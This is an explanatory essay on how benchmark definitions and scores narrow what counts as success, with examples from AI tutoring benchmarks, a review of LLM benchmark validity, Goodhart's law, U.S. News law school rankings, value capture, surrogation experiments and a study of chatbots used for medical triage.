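# How benchmark definitions narrow what counts as success on a task

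## How a task is turned into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. The items might be exam questions, faulty computer programs or transcripts of lessons. The scoring rule, or metric, turns each system's answers into a number. Companies cite the numbers when they release a model, and buyers, journalists and regulators read them.

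Some tasks are easy to score. A program either sorts a list correctly or it doesn't. Tutoring, diagnosis and personal advice are harder to score, because people disagree about what doing them well involves and nobody can observe it directly. Psychologists call a quality that a test-maker wants to measure but has to infer from other things a "construct". Before anyone can score an AI system on tutoring, someone has to decide what will count as good tutoring. People may continue to acknowledge that this definition is a rough stand-in, or developers, schools and ministries may slowly come to treat whatever the score covers as the definition of tutoring itself.

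### From a loose idea to a number

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) adapted a four-level scheme from political science to describe how a broad concept becomes a measurement. The *background concept* is everything people mean by a word. Someone narrows it to an explicit definition, the *systematized concept*, then builds *instruments* such as marking guidelines and scoring rules, and applies them to get *measurements*. Their worked example is measuring text that demeans social groups, but the same steps apply to measuring good tutoring.

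Parents, teachers and pupils would list many aims for good tutoring. They would want the pupil to understand fractions today and still be able to do them next month, to learn to check her own work, and not to come to hate mathematics. They would want the tutor to notice when she is tired, or when her trouble with fractions is really trouble with division. Some of these aims conflict, since a tutor who lets a pupil struggle may get worse results this week but better ones months later.

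Suppose a research group wants to compare AI systems that help twelve-year-olds with mathematics homework. It defines a good tutor as one that responds to a pupil's written mistake by finding the error and prompting the next step without giving away the answer. Wallach and colleagues require the definition at this stage to also connect the concept to things one can observe, through variables they call indicators, and to include a rule for combining them. The group picks three yes-or-no indicators (whether the reply locates the error, withholds the answer, and offers a hint the pupil could act on) and adds up the yeses.

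The benchmark already excludes whether the student will remember the lesson next month, how confident or tired the student is, and anything spoken. Adding up the points is also a judgement, because it lets a reply offset failure on one criterion by meeting the others. A reply that misidentifies the error but withholds the answer and offers a usable-looking hint scores two out of three, though a teacher might call it worthless.

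The group then builds the instrument. It collects 500 short transcripts, each ending at a pupil's mistake, and writes a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria for marking open-ended answers. The markers could be teachers, crowdworkers or an LLM judge, meaning a language model that marks another model's answers. They judge whether a hint looks like one a pupil would understand, but no pupil reads it. The benchmark also omits the tutor's later replies. Cost is often the reason for such choices. Wallach and colleagues note that cost and feasibility also often lead designers to revise the definition itself, so the instrument can shape the definition as well as follow from it.

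Finally, the group runs a system and reports 71%. The scope of that figure depends on which pupils made the mistakes. The average also hides where a system fails. Two systems could both score 71%, even if one fails at random and the other fails on nearly every answer from pupils who misread the question.

Anyone who measures a loose concept has to leave most of it out, so doing this is not a fault in itself. The scheme makes it visible what was left out. It also separates the question of whether the definition suits its purpose, which parents and teachers can help debate, from the more technical question of whether the rubric and the arithmetic match the definition.

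Wallach and colleagues object that machine learning researchers often go straight from a loose concept to an instrument for measuring it. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping in language models, came with only high-level definitions of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas, for instance about whether a true generalisation about a group can be a stereotype. Mathematical reasoning has a similar problem. MATH started from "problem-solving abilities" and FrontierMath from what AI might contribute to mathematical research, but both benchmarks are used to measure mathematical reasoning.

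### When a score supports a claim

Construct validity is how far a score supports claims about the construct. It depends on the claim and the setting, so a test can be valid for one claim but not another. The imaginary 71% might support the claim "this system usually responds sensibly to a written mistake in fractions" but give very little support to "this system teaches children mathematics". Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for construct validity.

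- *Face validity*: the definition and the instrument look reasonable to people who inspect them.
- *Content validity*: the definition covers the important parts of the concept, and the instrument matches the definition.
- *Convergent validity*: the scores agree with established measures of the same or a similar thing, such as ratings by experienced teachers who watch whole lessons.
- *Discriminant validity*: the scores don't simply track something else, such as the length or politeness of a reply.
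- *Predictive validity*: the scores predict something outside the test, such as pupils' marks a month later.
- *Hypothesis validity*: the scores bear out what researchers already know about the concept.
- *Consequential validity*: this covers the effects of the measuring and of the uses people make of the scores, intended or not.

For tutoring, predictive evidence is harder to gather than evidence of content validity because it requires an outcome measure, which tracks what happens to the person served rather than the quality of the answer. Examining content validity would show that the benchmark leaves out the pupil, the kind of gap psychometricians call construct underrepresentation.

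*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of this work benchmark makers do. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the rest. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, cut those to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. The reviewers answered the same long list of questions about every paper. Two of them independently read a random 46 papers, as a check on how much the answers depended on the reviewer.

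| What the reviewers recorded | Share of benchmarks | Agreement between reviewers (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Paper defines what it measures | 78.2% | 0.073 |
| Definition is contested (among papers that give one) | 47.8% | 0.317 |
| Benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% | 0.146 |
| Scoring uses exact matching, at least in part | 81.3% | 0.512 |
| Paper offers evidence of validity | 53.4% | 0.305 |

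Average agreement over all 30 questions was 0.524, which Bean and colleagues describe as moderate. But the right-hand column shows that agreement was weak on most of the findings people are most likely to quote. Two reviewers gave the same answer about whether a paper defined its subject about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses, so the 78.2% figure for that question is rough. The share of contested definitions is also rough. The raw counts in the appendix, 225 contested and 203 widely agreed, put it slightly above half. It seems safe to say that about half of these benchmarks measure something whose meaning is in dispute, and that few use a whole task as a person would encounter it at work.

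The figure for exact matching is more reliable: 40.7% of the benchmarks used only this method, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to a stored one. Human ratings were used in 13.0% and LLM judges in 17.1%. In tutoring, a good hint has no stored answer, so a designer who wants exact matching has a reason to replace "help this pupil" with "solve this pupil's problem", which does have one. The reviewers considered 119 benchmarks realistic in themselves, but found only 23 papers that compared their results with a more realistic setting.

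One result in the appendix, however, suggests that benchmark authors seldom claim more than their definitions allow. Reviewers judged whether a paper's claims stayed within the scope of its own definition. They answered yes 435 times and no 18 times, and agreed well with each other on this question (0.854). But a definition as broad as "reasoning" permits broad claims. Bean and colleagues use the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They find it generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but want more clarity where interpretation stretches from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". Their sample omits benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, where authors may be less careful. Still, if scores come to stand for more than they measure, a good part of that probably happens after publication, among the people who use them.

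### The number in other people's hands

People who use scores mostly want to compare things. Sociologists call this commensuration, which *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines as the comparison of different entities according to a common metric. For example, a patient tutor that asks questions might score 71 and a brisk one that explains might score 74. These scores help a school that has one afternoon to choose among forty products, but they also turn a difference in kind into a difference in amount. Rankings and indices go further by combining several measures. *What's New with Numbers?* (Mennicken and Espeland, 2019) observes that such aggregates often "take on a life of their own" as they circulate away from where they were produced. An official who sees a 71 in a briefing cannot tell from the number that someone decided to produce it by adding up three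 yes-or-no indicators.

Metric capture occurs when a person or organisation goes beyond using a metric for comparison and adopts it as a goal, in place of the richer aim it stood for. Philosophers study one form of this as value capture, and accounting researchers study another as surrogation. A company that drills its model on a rubric to win a contract, while its staff privately think the rubric is silly, is gaming the metric. This becomes capture when the staff no longer think the rubric is silly.

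The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that Goodhart had in mind genuine regularities that depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997, according to Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*. In the tutoring case, higher-scoring systems might really teach better as long as nobody trains on the rubric, because careful developers produce both good hints and good lessons. Once developers train on the rubric, that reason for expecting higher scores to go with better teaching is gone.

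Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a metric can diverge from the goal it is meant to measure. The simplest, which they call *regressional* Goodhart, affects every imperfect metric, even when nobody is gaming it. If a metric is M = G + e, where G is true quality and e is random error, then choosing the systems with the highest M selects partly for quality and partly for lucky error. When G and e are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, a system that scores 20 points above average is, on average, only 10 points better than average in true quality.

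In the *extremal* variety, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range fails outside it. For example, more hints may help a pupil up to a point, but a system tuned to give as many as possible goes well past it. In the *causal* variety, someone acts on the metric without affecting the goal, as when a developer trains a model to end every reply with a question. In the *adversarial* variety, someone else exploits the metric for their own aims. For example, a vendor might get hold of the test transcripts.

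Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is closest to that adversarial case. The more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. The second half goes beyond Goodhart's law because it covers damage to the activity as well as to the number. In an American school experiment in Texarkana around 1970, for example, private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind, and their pay depended on each child's gains on an achievement test. An outside evaluator found that they were teaching the answers to items on the final test. Most people thought this was scandalous, but the contractors replied that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test.

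### Omission, optimisation and redefinition

The Texarkana case involves three claims that are easy to confuse. The test covered only part of what the children needed to learn (omission). The contractors changed their teaching to raise the score (optimisation). They also maintained that raising the score was the job (redefinition), although hardly anyone accepted that in this case. Each claim can be true without the others, and each needs its own evidence.

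To show that a benchmark leaves out part of what it is meant to measure, one has to find a part that can change without changing the score. Comparing the rubric with teachers' accounts of their work may be enough. A weak correlation between scores and pupils' learning also suggests an omission, though noise in either measure could produce it too.

Showing that someone has optimised for a metric requires a record of them changing something in order to raise it, such as using the rubric as the reward in a training run, paying staff a bonus, or moving lesson time to test practice. A rising score is not enough, because better tutoring would raise it too. Better evidence is a score that rises while an independent measure of the same construct stays the same. Optimisation can be harmless, since working to raise the metric improves the tutoring if the metric follows the goal closely enough over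 the range in question.

To show that a benchmark has redefined success, the evidence has to come from people's beliefs, decisions or rules. Teachers might now describe good tutoring in the rubric's terms when they used to describe it otherwise, a school might have stopped observing lessons once it had the scores, or a contract or regulation might count a system as a tutor if it scores above 70. A poor correlation between score and learning isn't evidence of redefinition, because everyone concerned may know that the score is poor and use it only because they have nothing better. A score could also predict learning very well and still replace learning as people's idea of success, and the problem would become visible only when the score stopped predicting learning.

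It is sometimes hard to tell whether a benchmark has changed what people count as success. A researcher who writes "by tutoring we mean the following" has only defined the term, which is harmless as long as the definition is used for its original purpose. A ministry that buys the top-scoring product may just be saving time. The evidence of redefinition is much stronger when people see signs of a problem the benchmark doesn't measure, such as a report that pupils forget everything within a month, and treat them as irrelevant.

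### Construct drift

A test that measured its construct well when it was new can measure it less well later. This change, called construct drift, can happen in two opposite directions.

The activity a test is meant to represent can change while the test stays the same. *When the Target Domain Changes* (Gui, 2026) argues that this is happening with the English examinations universities use in admissions, such as TOEFL and IELTS. Candidates sit them without help, but once admitted, students increasingly read, draft, translate and summarise with AI tools. A good score still supports the claim that someone can handle academic English unaided, but it gives weaker support to the broader claim that they are ready for academic communication as people now practise it. The usual quality checks would miss this problem, because markers would still agree with one another and scores would still correlate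 with other English tests that also assume unaided work. Gui distinguishes this drift, which explains how a gap between test and activity can open over time, from construct underrepresentation, which describes a gap at a given moment.

Gui presents the idea as a hypothesis, with no new data, and says that researchers still need to find out how students and staff use AI across disciplines. The idea can be overstated, because a student needs a fair amount of unaided English to tell whether an AI summary is accurate. The link between test scores and later success was also weak already. Gui cites work in which scores on the Duolingo English Test predicted some postgraduate results but did so weakly or not at all for some undergraduate groups. Adding AI skills to the tests to reflect how students now work would also have a drawback. Mostly non-native speakers have to take these tests, so the change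 would screen international students for something their native-speaking classmates never have to demonstrate.

Records of behaviour can drift in the same way. *Transiciones tecnológicas y los límites de la inferencia en sistemas educativos adaptativos* (Paz, 2026) discusses mathematics and physics courses in which more students stayed enrolled and never submitted work. Paz attributes the trend to students moving their effort elsewhere once digital tools made it easier to put things off, rather than to falling ability. The data don't establish the cause, and Paz doesn't claim that they do, but under either explanation a statistic can stay regular while the behaviour behind it changes.

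In the other direction, people's idea of the activity shrinks to what the test covers, while the test and perhaps the activity itself stay the same. This is redefinition seen over time. One history that Mennicken and Espeland cite is John Carson's study of the part standardised testing played in defining merit in France and the United States. The National Academies' *Measurement in the Social Sciences* records a similar, more technical point, George Bohrnstedt's observation that indicators often turn out to determine a construct instead of just reflecting it. Bohrnstedt was talking about how researchers build indices, where the chosen components may simply make up the thing measured. His observation gives some reason to expect meanings to follow measures, but it isn't evidence that any particular group of people has changed its idea of an activity.

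The two directions also differ in how researchers could detect them. With the English examinations, researchers can watch what students do. When the accepted meaning moves towards the test, the visible gap closes, and some of the validity checks improve every year. Teachers who had trained with the tutoring rubric for a decade would probably rate its coverage more highly than teachers do at the start, and researchers who surveyed them would count that as improved content validity. Evidence against that improvement would have to date from before the rubric's success, and could come from earlier syllabuses and job descriptions or from its first users' complaints about what it left out.

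## Law school rankings, step counts and staff bonuses: scores that became goals

Showing that a score has changed people's idea of success requires knowing what that idea was beforehand. American law schools are a good case because their ranking began at a known date, and people who had worked without it were still in their jobs when sociologists interviewed them. *U.S. News & World Report* published its first list of top law schools in 1987 and has ranked the schools every year since 1990.

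The sociologists Wendy Espeland, co-author of the 1998 paper on commensuration, and Michael Sauder studied reactivity, in which people change what they do because someone is measuring it. They set out their argument in the article *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and the full study in the book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016). They held more than 200 interviews with deans, other administrators and students, and read online discussions in which applicants compared schools.

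### Law schools under the ranking

In the years of the study, a school's score was a weighted sum of measures, none of which assessed teaching directly. Reputation surveys of law professors, deans, and a sample of lawyers and judges made up 40%. Entering students' test scores and university grades, together with the share of applicants the school rejected, made up 25%. Graduates' employment and their results in the bar exam required to practise law made up 20%, and spending, staffing and the library made up the other 15%.

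The ranking also left out what made one school different from another. In *Value Capture*, which builds on Espeland and Sauder's work, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) stresses that law schools used to pursue different missions. Some trained legal scholars, some trained corporate lawyers, and others served a local community or groups with little access to the profession. Choosing among these schools made applicants think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. A school that kept an unusual mission after the ranking began would usually drop some places, and then lose donations and applicants.

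Espeland and Sauder trace the changes to two mechanisms. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, an expectation that comes true because people act on it. Suppose two schools are equally good, but small errors in the data put one at 38th and the other at 46th. Strong applicants prefer the first, its entering test scores rise, and the next year it really does score higher on the ranking formula. Reputation surveys can also reinforce earlier rankings, because few professors know much about most of the schools they rate, and some fall back on what they remember of previous lists.

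The other mechanism is commensuration, which put every school on one scale. The difference between a school for community lawyers and a school for legal scholars became a difference in rank of, say, thirty places. Rank is also relative, so a school could improve its teaching, its library and its graduates' prospects and still fall because others had improved faster. Its dean would then have to explain the fall to alumni and trustees.

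The rankings affected schools in three ways, first by changing how they spent money. Schools shifted scholarships towards applicants with high test scores, which left less for applicants who needed help with the fees. They also spent heavily on brochures for professors at other schools, who filled in the reputation survey. According to Nguyen's account of the book, the entering class's grades and test scores and the graduates' employment rate mattered most to the ranking. Reputation officially had more weight, but a dean could do little to change it in a year, whereas scholarships could attract a class with better test scores by the autumn.

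The rankings also changed the daily work of law school staff. Admissions officers who had weighed an applicant's whole file became more cautious about anyone whose test score would lower the school's figures. Careers advisers spent time tracking down graduates to find out whether they had jobs, because a graduate who could not be reached might count against the school. This left them less time to advise students.

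Law schools also gamed the rankings, which Espeland and Sauder define as trying to improve the number without improving what it stands for. Some schools moved applicants with low scores into part-time programmes, whose students U.S. News did not count at the time, or took them as transfers in the second year, when their scores no longer counted. Schools gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs that covered the date for counting employment. Some discouraged professors from taking leave in the autumn, because the magazine counted staff then.

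All this is strong evidence of omission and optimisation, but weaker evidence of redefinition, even though Espeland and Sauder call the second effect a redefinition of work. A careers adviser who spends the spring telephoning last year's graduates may still think her real job is giving advice, and resent the calls. Nguyen makes a similar distinction and says that perverse incentives could explain the schools' behaviour, since administrators had to follow the ranking whatever they valued.

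The applicants are a more convincing case. Some were also responding to incentives, because employers read the rankings, but Espeland and Sauder found that most seemed to care about rank directly. They assumed that the aim was to get into the best school and that the ranking showed which school was best. This is close to redefinition, because it concerns how applicants understood the choice itself. The online discussions are a skewed sample, though, because applicants who post about law school rankings are likely to be the ones who care most about them. It may also be too generous to picture applicants before the ranking reading mission statements and reflecting on what they wanted, since law had a steep hierarchy of prestige long before 1987.

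### Leaving the ranking

In November 2022 Yale Law School, which had come first in the U.S. News rankings every year since 1990, announced that it would stop supplying data for them. Harvard did the same that day, and dozens of other schools followed over the next few months. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the formula penalised schools for supporting students who went into public-interest work and for giving aid according to need.

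The schools could not get off the list by refusing to fill in the forms. U.S. News changed its formula but kept ranking them, using figures they must publish for the American Bar Association, which accredits them.

| Part of the score | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation among law academics | 25% | 12.5% |
| Reputation among lawyers and judges | 15% | 12.5% |
| Entering students' test scores | 11.25% | 5% |
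| Entering students' university grades | 8.75% | 4% |
| Graduates' jobs ten months on | 14% | 33% |
| Passing the bar exam at the first attempt | 3% | 18% |
| Passing it within two years | not counted | 7% |
| Spending per student | 10% | not counted |

U.S. News also began to give full credit for public-interest fellowships that schools fund themselves, which addressed one of the main complaints. Those who are ranked can therefore get a formula changed, at least if the most famous of them act together. It was harder to stop people from judging schools by a single list. American dental schools had more success in the 1990s, when they jointly refused to take part in the reputation survey and U.S. News, which had no comparable public data to use instead, stopped ranking them.

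Gerken's complaint that the ranking discouraged public-interest law shows that, after more than thirty years of rankings, she still had an idea of legal education independent of them. That counts against the bleakest account, in which the schools had forgotten their purpose. But Yale had less to lose than any other school, and a school ranked 80th might have agreed with her without daring to withdraw. Withdrawing is also easier than admitting a different class of students, and the announcements alone don't show whether any school changed whom it admitted.

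### What applicants gain from a public score

A law degree takes three years and can leave a student with a six-figure debt. Before the ranking, applicants who knew no lawyers had little to help them choose a school except brochures and general reputation, which both favour schools that are already well known or good at advertising. A school could describe itself as devoted to the local community while most of its graduates failed the bar exam, and an outsider would have had trouble finding out.

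Law schools had a lot of room to choose what counted as employment. After the market for new lawyers collapsed in 2008, many schools continued to advertise that around nine in ten graduates were employed, a figure that could include part-time work and jobs that needed no law degree. Graduates and campaigners protested, and the Bar Association made schools publish a breakdown by type of job. Applicants could then see that some schools with high advertised rates were placing only about half their graduates in full-time legal work.

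Defenders of public scores can fairly claim this as a success for measurement. It is less clearly a success for ranking, since the detailed table exposed the flattering figures that the old formula had rewarded. A formula that gave 40% of its weight to reputation also could not do much to correct inflated reputations. The 2023 version, which gives 58% to jobs and exam results, is better suited to that. A defender might add that nobody would have checked the employment figures so closely if schools had not been competing on them, which seems plausible.

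A ranking can also help an applicant who has a different idea of the best school. Nguyen imagines someone who wants to work for immigration reform and knows that a degree from a prominent school will bring influence. She uses the information in the ranking but keeps her own aim, choosing a somewhat lower-ranked school that will teach her to do activist work. Espeland and Sauder concluded that most applicants didn't use rankings this way.

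### A holiday with step counters

Nguyen opens the paper with a case in which nobody was competing for money or places. A relative of his went on a long European holiday with two old friends, John and Shelley, expecting museums, operas and long dinners. John and Shelley both wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. The step count was clearer than anything else they had to weigh, and the Fitbits didn't measure time spent with friends.

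Nguyen calls this value capture. It happens when someone whose values are rich or still forming lives in a setting that offers a simple, explicit version of them, often a number. The person adopts that version unaltered, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life. A person who aims for 10,000 steps a day for three months, then asks whether she feels better and drops the target if she doesn't, still controls the proxy. Her values have been captured if she stops asking, or if the answer no longer affects whether she keeps the target.

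The change may not show in what people say. Nguyen distinguishes wholesale capture, in which people describe their values differently, from application capture, in which they describe their values the same way but use the metric to judge each case. An academic may say all her life that she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge every article she writes by its citations. A survey that asked academics what they value would miss this kind of redefinition. To detect it, a researcher would have to observe which criteria they use to judge particular pieces of work.

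The holiday story is one person's account of two others, who may simply have disliked opera. Nguyen takes a stronger example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The committee behind the United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, issued the first figures with a long report that called the ranking a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to move up the list, although no money or other concrete reward depended on it. Prestige is still an incentive, but a much weaker one than those law schools faced. The case also suggests that publishing caveats alongside a score does little to protect against capture.

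Nguyen treats the existence of value capture as an established fact and spends most of the paper on what is wrong with it. The argument has five steps:

1. People live better when they can adjust their goals in the light of how life goes under them.
2. An institution's metric has to mean the same thing to strangers in many places, and people have to be able to add the results up. Its designers therefore leave out whatever depends on local knowledge or personal feeling.
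3. For the same reason, the people who use the metric cannot alter it to suit themselves.
4. A captured person adopts the metric as it stands.
5. Capture therefore stops the adjustment described in the first step, and people end up with goals that fit them worse than ones they could have worked out.

The first step comes from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who holds that people learn what to value partly by trying out a goal and noticing whether it absorbs or bores them. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he aimed at harder and harder grades, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He came to enjoy the sport when he aimed instead at climbing with elegance and control. A climber captured by the grades would have taken the misery as a reason to train harder.

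For the second step Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter. In England people once measured land in hides, a hide being enough land to support a family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, so a king who gave each soldier one hide gave them all roughly the same living. But only local people could say how large a hide was in a given place. A distant official who had never seen the land could administer acres much more easily, although ten acres might make one soldier comfortable and leave another hungry. Nguyen concludes that replacing a bad metric with a better one will not solve the problem, because the features that make a metric useful to a large institution also make it a poor thing to live by.

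People adopt such metrics anyway, and not only for money. Nguyen offers several reasons. Numbers are easy to take in, and psychologists have found that people more readily believe what they can process easily. A shared metric also makes it easy for people to justify themselves to others. And it brings one of the pleasures of games into ordinary life, since players always know their goal and how well they are doing.

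An obvious objection to those reasons is that a Fitbit can seem to give people more control over their lives. People often buy one because they expect it to influence their behavior. They want to exercise but know their resolve is weak, so they choose a simple goal that will get them out of the house. If it works, they are doing what they wanted to do all along.

Nguyen accepts a good deal of this. An early version of the paper argued that capture violates people's autonomy, but Nguyen dropped that argument after reading philosophers, many of them feminists, who had shown how much of anyone's values come from other people. Nguyen still argues that agreeing to a package of values doesn't make them suit the person any better. It is like accepting a phone's licence terms, which one must take or leave as a whole. A poor fit may still be worth accepting. For someone who would otherwise spend every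 evening on the sofa, a crude goal that works is probably better than a subtle one that doesn't, and the argument doesn't rule that out.

The first step is also more persuasive about hobbies than about jobs. If Nguyen climbs for elegance instead of difficulty, nobody else is affected, but if a surgeon finds infection rates tedious and aims at elegant operations instead, the patients bear the result. Nguyen extends the argument to groups, and allows that some goals, such as vaccination rates and carbon emissions, are best pursued with one precise target that everyone shares. Nguyen ends by recommending something like federalism, with some values set for whole societies and others left to small groups or individuals, but doesn't say where professional work should fall. It is hard to see how a general rule could settle that, since a profession has to answer both to the particular client and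 to a public that needs some way of checking its work.

### Paying people on a measure

Accounting researchers have studied a similar change, which they call surrogation, in the laboratory, where they can vary the incentives. Companies choose measures to represent their strategy, such as a survey score for customer satisfaction, and managers surrogate when they act as though the score were customer satisfaction itself. The term goes back to the accounting theorist Yuji Ijiri, who in 1975 described figures as surrogates for the things they represent.

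Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether how managers are paid affects this tendency. They started from a theory of judgement by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, in which people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing the switch. A manager asked whether customers are satisfied, for example, might answer with the survey score. Choi, Hecht and Tayler predicted that paying managers on a single measure would make the easier question even more prominent, while paying them on several measures of the same strategic aim would make the switch less tempting, since no single measure could stand in for the aim. Two experiments supported both predictions, with surrogation most common among people paid on one measure and less common among those paid on several.

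School rankings are a rough parallel outside the laboratory. In 2006, Sauder and Espeland compared law schools with business schools and argued that business schools were under less pressure from any one list because several publications ranked them by different methods. A dean whose school is 12th in one ranking and 25th in another can hardly treat either as the true measure of the school.

*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), a second paper by the same three accounting researchers, examined whether managers surrogate less when they have a say in the strategy. Managers who chose the strategy surrogated less, but to the researchers' surprise, those who only deliberated about it did not. The researchers conclude that taking part in the choice appears to be both necessary and sufficient for reducing surrogation. "Necessary" can only apply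 to the kinds of involvement they compared, because their earlier paper had already found another way to reduce it. Still, the result suggests that the common practice of consulting staff about goals that someone else will set may not reduce surrogation.

The managers in these experiments chose the strategy, which is different from choosing how to measure it. Nguyen describes a case where people did both. Humanities departments at Nguyen's university worked together to resist budget cuts and agreed on their own targets, which in the slightly fictionalised version were 5% more posts and a 20% rise in the representation of people of colour among the staff. Nguyen also wanted to push for creative work and a wider range of intellectual interests, but no one knew how to track those over the years, so the departments left them out. Although the departments set the targets themselves, the targets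 were narrow because many people had to agree on them and follow them over time. Taking part in the choice may help people remember what a measure stands for, but it doesn't make the unmeasured parts of the aim easier to measure.

A later experiment shows how hard it is to detect surrogation. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, recruited 80 people online to play the general manager of a city's water treatment plant. The plant needed to cut costs, and a consultant had proposed nine ways of treating the water, all within acceptable limits but with warnings that quality might suffer. Half the participants received a fixed 100,000 units of play money, worth five dollars. The other half received 20% of whatever the plant saved. Akinyele measured surrogation by which option participants chose, with higher-numbered options indicating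 more of it.

Participants on fixed pay chose option 4.56 on average, and those on the bonus chose 6.98. The difference is about one standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind. Akinyele also varied the culture of the organisation. Half the participants read that the city council was rigid and wanted the greatest saving regardless of the consultant's warnings, and the rest read that it was flexible and would take the warnings into account. Their later answers confirmed that they had noticed the description, but it made little difference to their choices. The average was 6.03 under the rigid council and 5.58 under the flexible one, a gap that could easily be chance. With only 40 people reading each description, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

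The participants' choices of water treatment are clear evidence of optimisation, but they cannot show whether anyone's idea of the job had changed. A participant who had come to think that running the plant well meant saving money would pick a cheap option, and so would one who knew the water would be worse but wanted the bonus. Akinyele also conflates optimisation with a changed idea of the job elsewhere, giving as an example of surrogation lecturers who raise their students' marks near the end of term to get better evaluations. Lecturers who do that usually still know the difference between good teaching and a good evaluation. In an example from the same paper that is closer to surrogation, auditors work through a prescribed programme of checks and may come to believe that completing it makes a good audit, although the programme is only a minimum.

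An experiment would have to remove the money to separate the two explanations. If participants who had been paid based on savings kept choosing the cheap water after the bonus ended, or advised a friend in another city to choose it, greed would no longer explain their behavior. Law school applicants come closer to passing such a test than the participants at the imaginary plant, because many applicants seemed to care about a school's rank for its own sake.

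Researchers have also tried making the measurement system itself flexible. In an experiment on product innovation, *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) found that this made people surrogate less under some conditions. That fits Nguyen's third step, in which a good part of the harm comes from people's inability to alter the metric they live under. But a ranking needs a shared formula, so U.S. News could not let each law school adjust its own.

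## Diagnosis: from medical exam questions to patients

Medical licensing exams also need a uniform format, because every new doctor in a country has to meet the same standard. Exam boards have therefore written thousands of multiple-choice questions, each with a recorded answer. These suited AI researchers because a program can mark the answers and the public understands what passing means. In 2021 Jin and colleagues collected such questions in MedQA, which became the most widely used benchmark for medical question answering. A human needs about 60% to pass. Google's Flan-PaLM model scored 67.6% in December 2022, and within three years the best models answered nearly every question correctly.

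A person who passes a medical exam has also spent years seeing patients under supervision, so their score adds to what their teachers already know about them. A language model has had none of that training, so the same score is weaker evidence of how it would do with a patient.

### What an exam question settles in advance

Suppose a man of 20 gets a terrible headache at the cinema. An exam question about him might describe pain that peaked within seconds, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light, then list five possible diagnoses. The correct one is subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours.

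The examiner has already done much of a doctor's work here. The question gives all the necessary facts, so nobody has to ask how quickly the pain came on. It also leaves out irrelevant details, such as the man's late nights and unfinished coursework. Only one of the five answers is right, whereas a doctor at this stage might be considering meningitis and migraine as well. And nobody has to act on the answer by persuading the man to leave his friends and go to hospital.

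### People using chatbots at home

Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK to do this work themselves in a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks described earlier. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including the headache at the cinema, and revised them until they agreed on the best of five courses of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain each set of symptoms, and their combined lists became the answer key.

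Participants played the patient, saying which service they needed and naming the conditions that had led them to choose it. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

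The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and later counted how often each model mentioned a relevant condition in its conversations with participants.

| Model | Names a relevant condition, working alone | Mentions one when talking with a participant | Picks the right course of action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
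| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Of the three models, Command R+ ranked last at naming conditions on its own and first in conversation, although the margins of error for the conversation results overlap.

The people using the models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases, while the control group did so in 47%, according to The Decoder. They chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

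The study's best-known result, the drop from about 95% to about 34%, concerns naming conditions, where the models look strongest. The models alone averaged only 56.3% on what to do next, so that score had less room to fall. The scoring rule for conditions also favours long lists, since one match was enough and wrong guesses were not penalised, and participants listed 1.33 conditions on average. For someone at home, the course of action probably matters more than the name of the condition, because a person who calls an ambulance for a brain haemorrhage has done the important thing even without knowing what it is.

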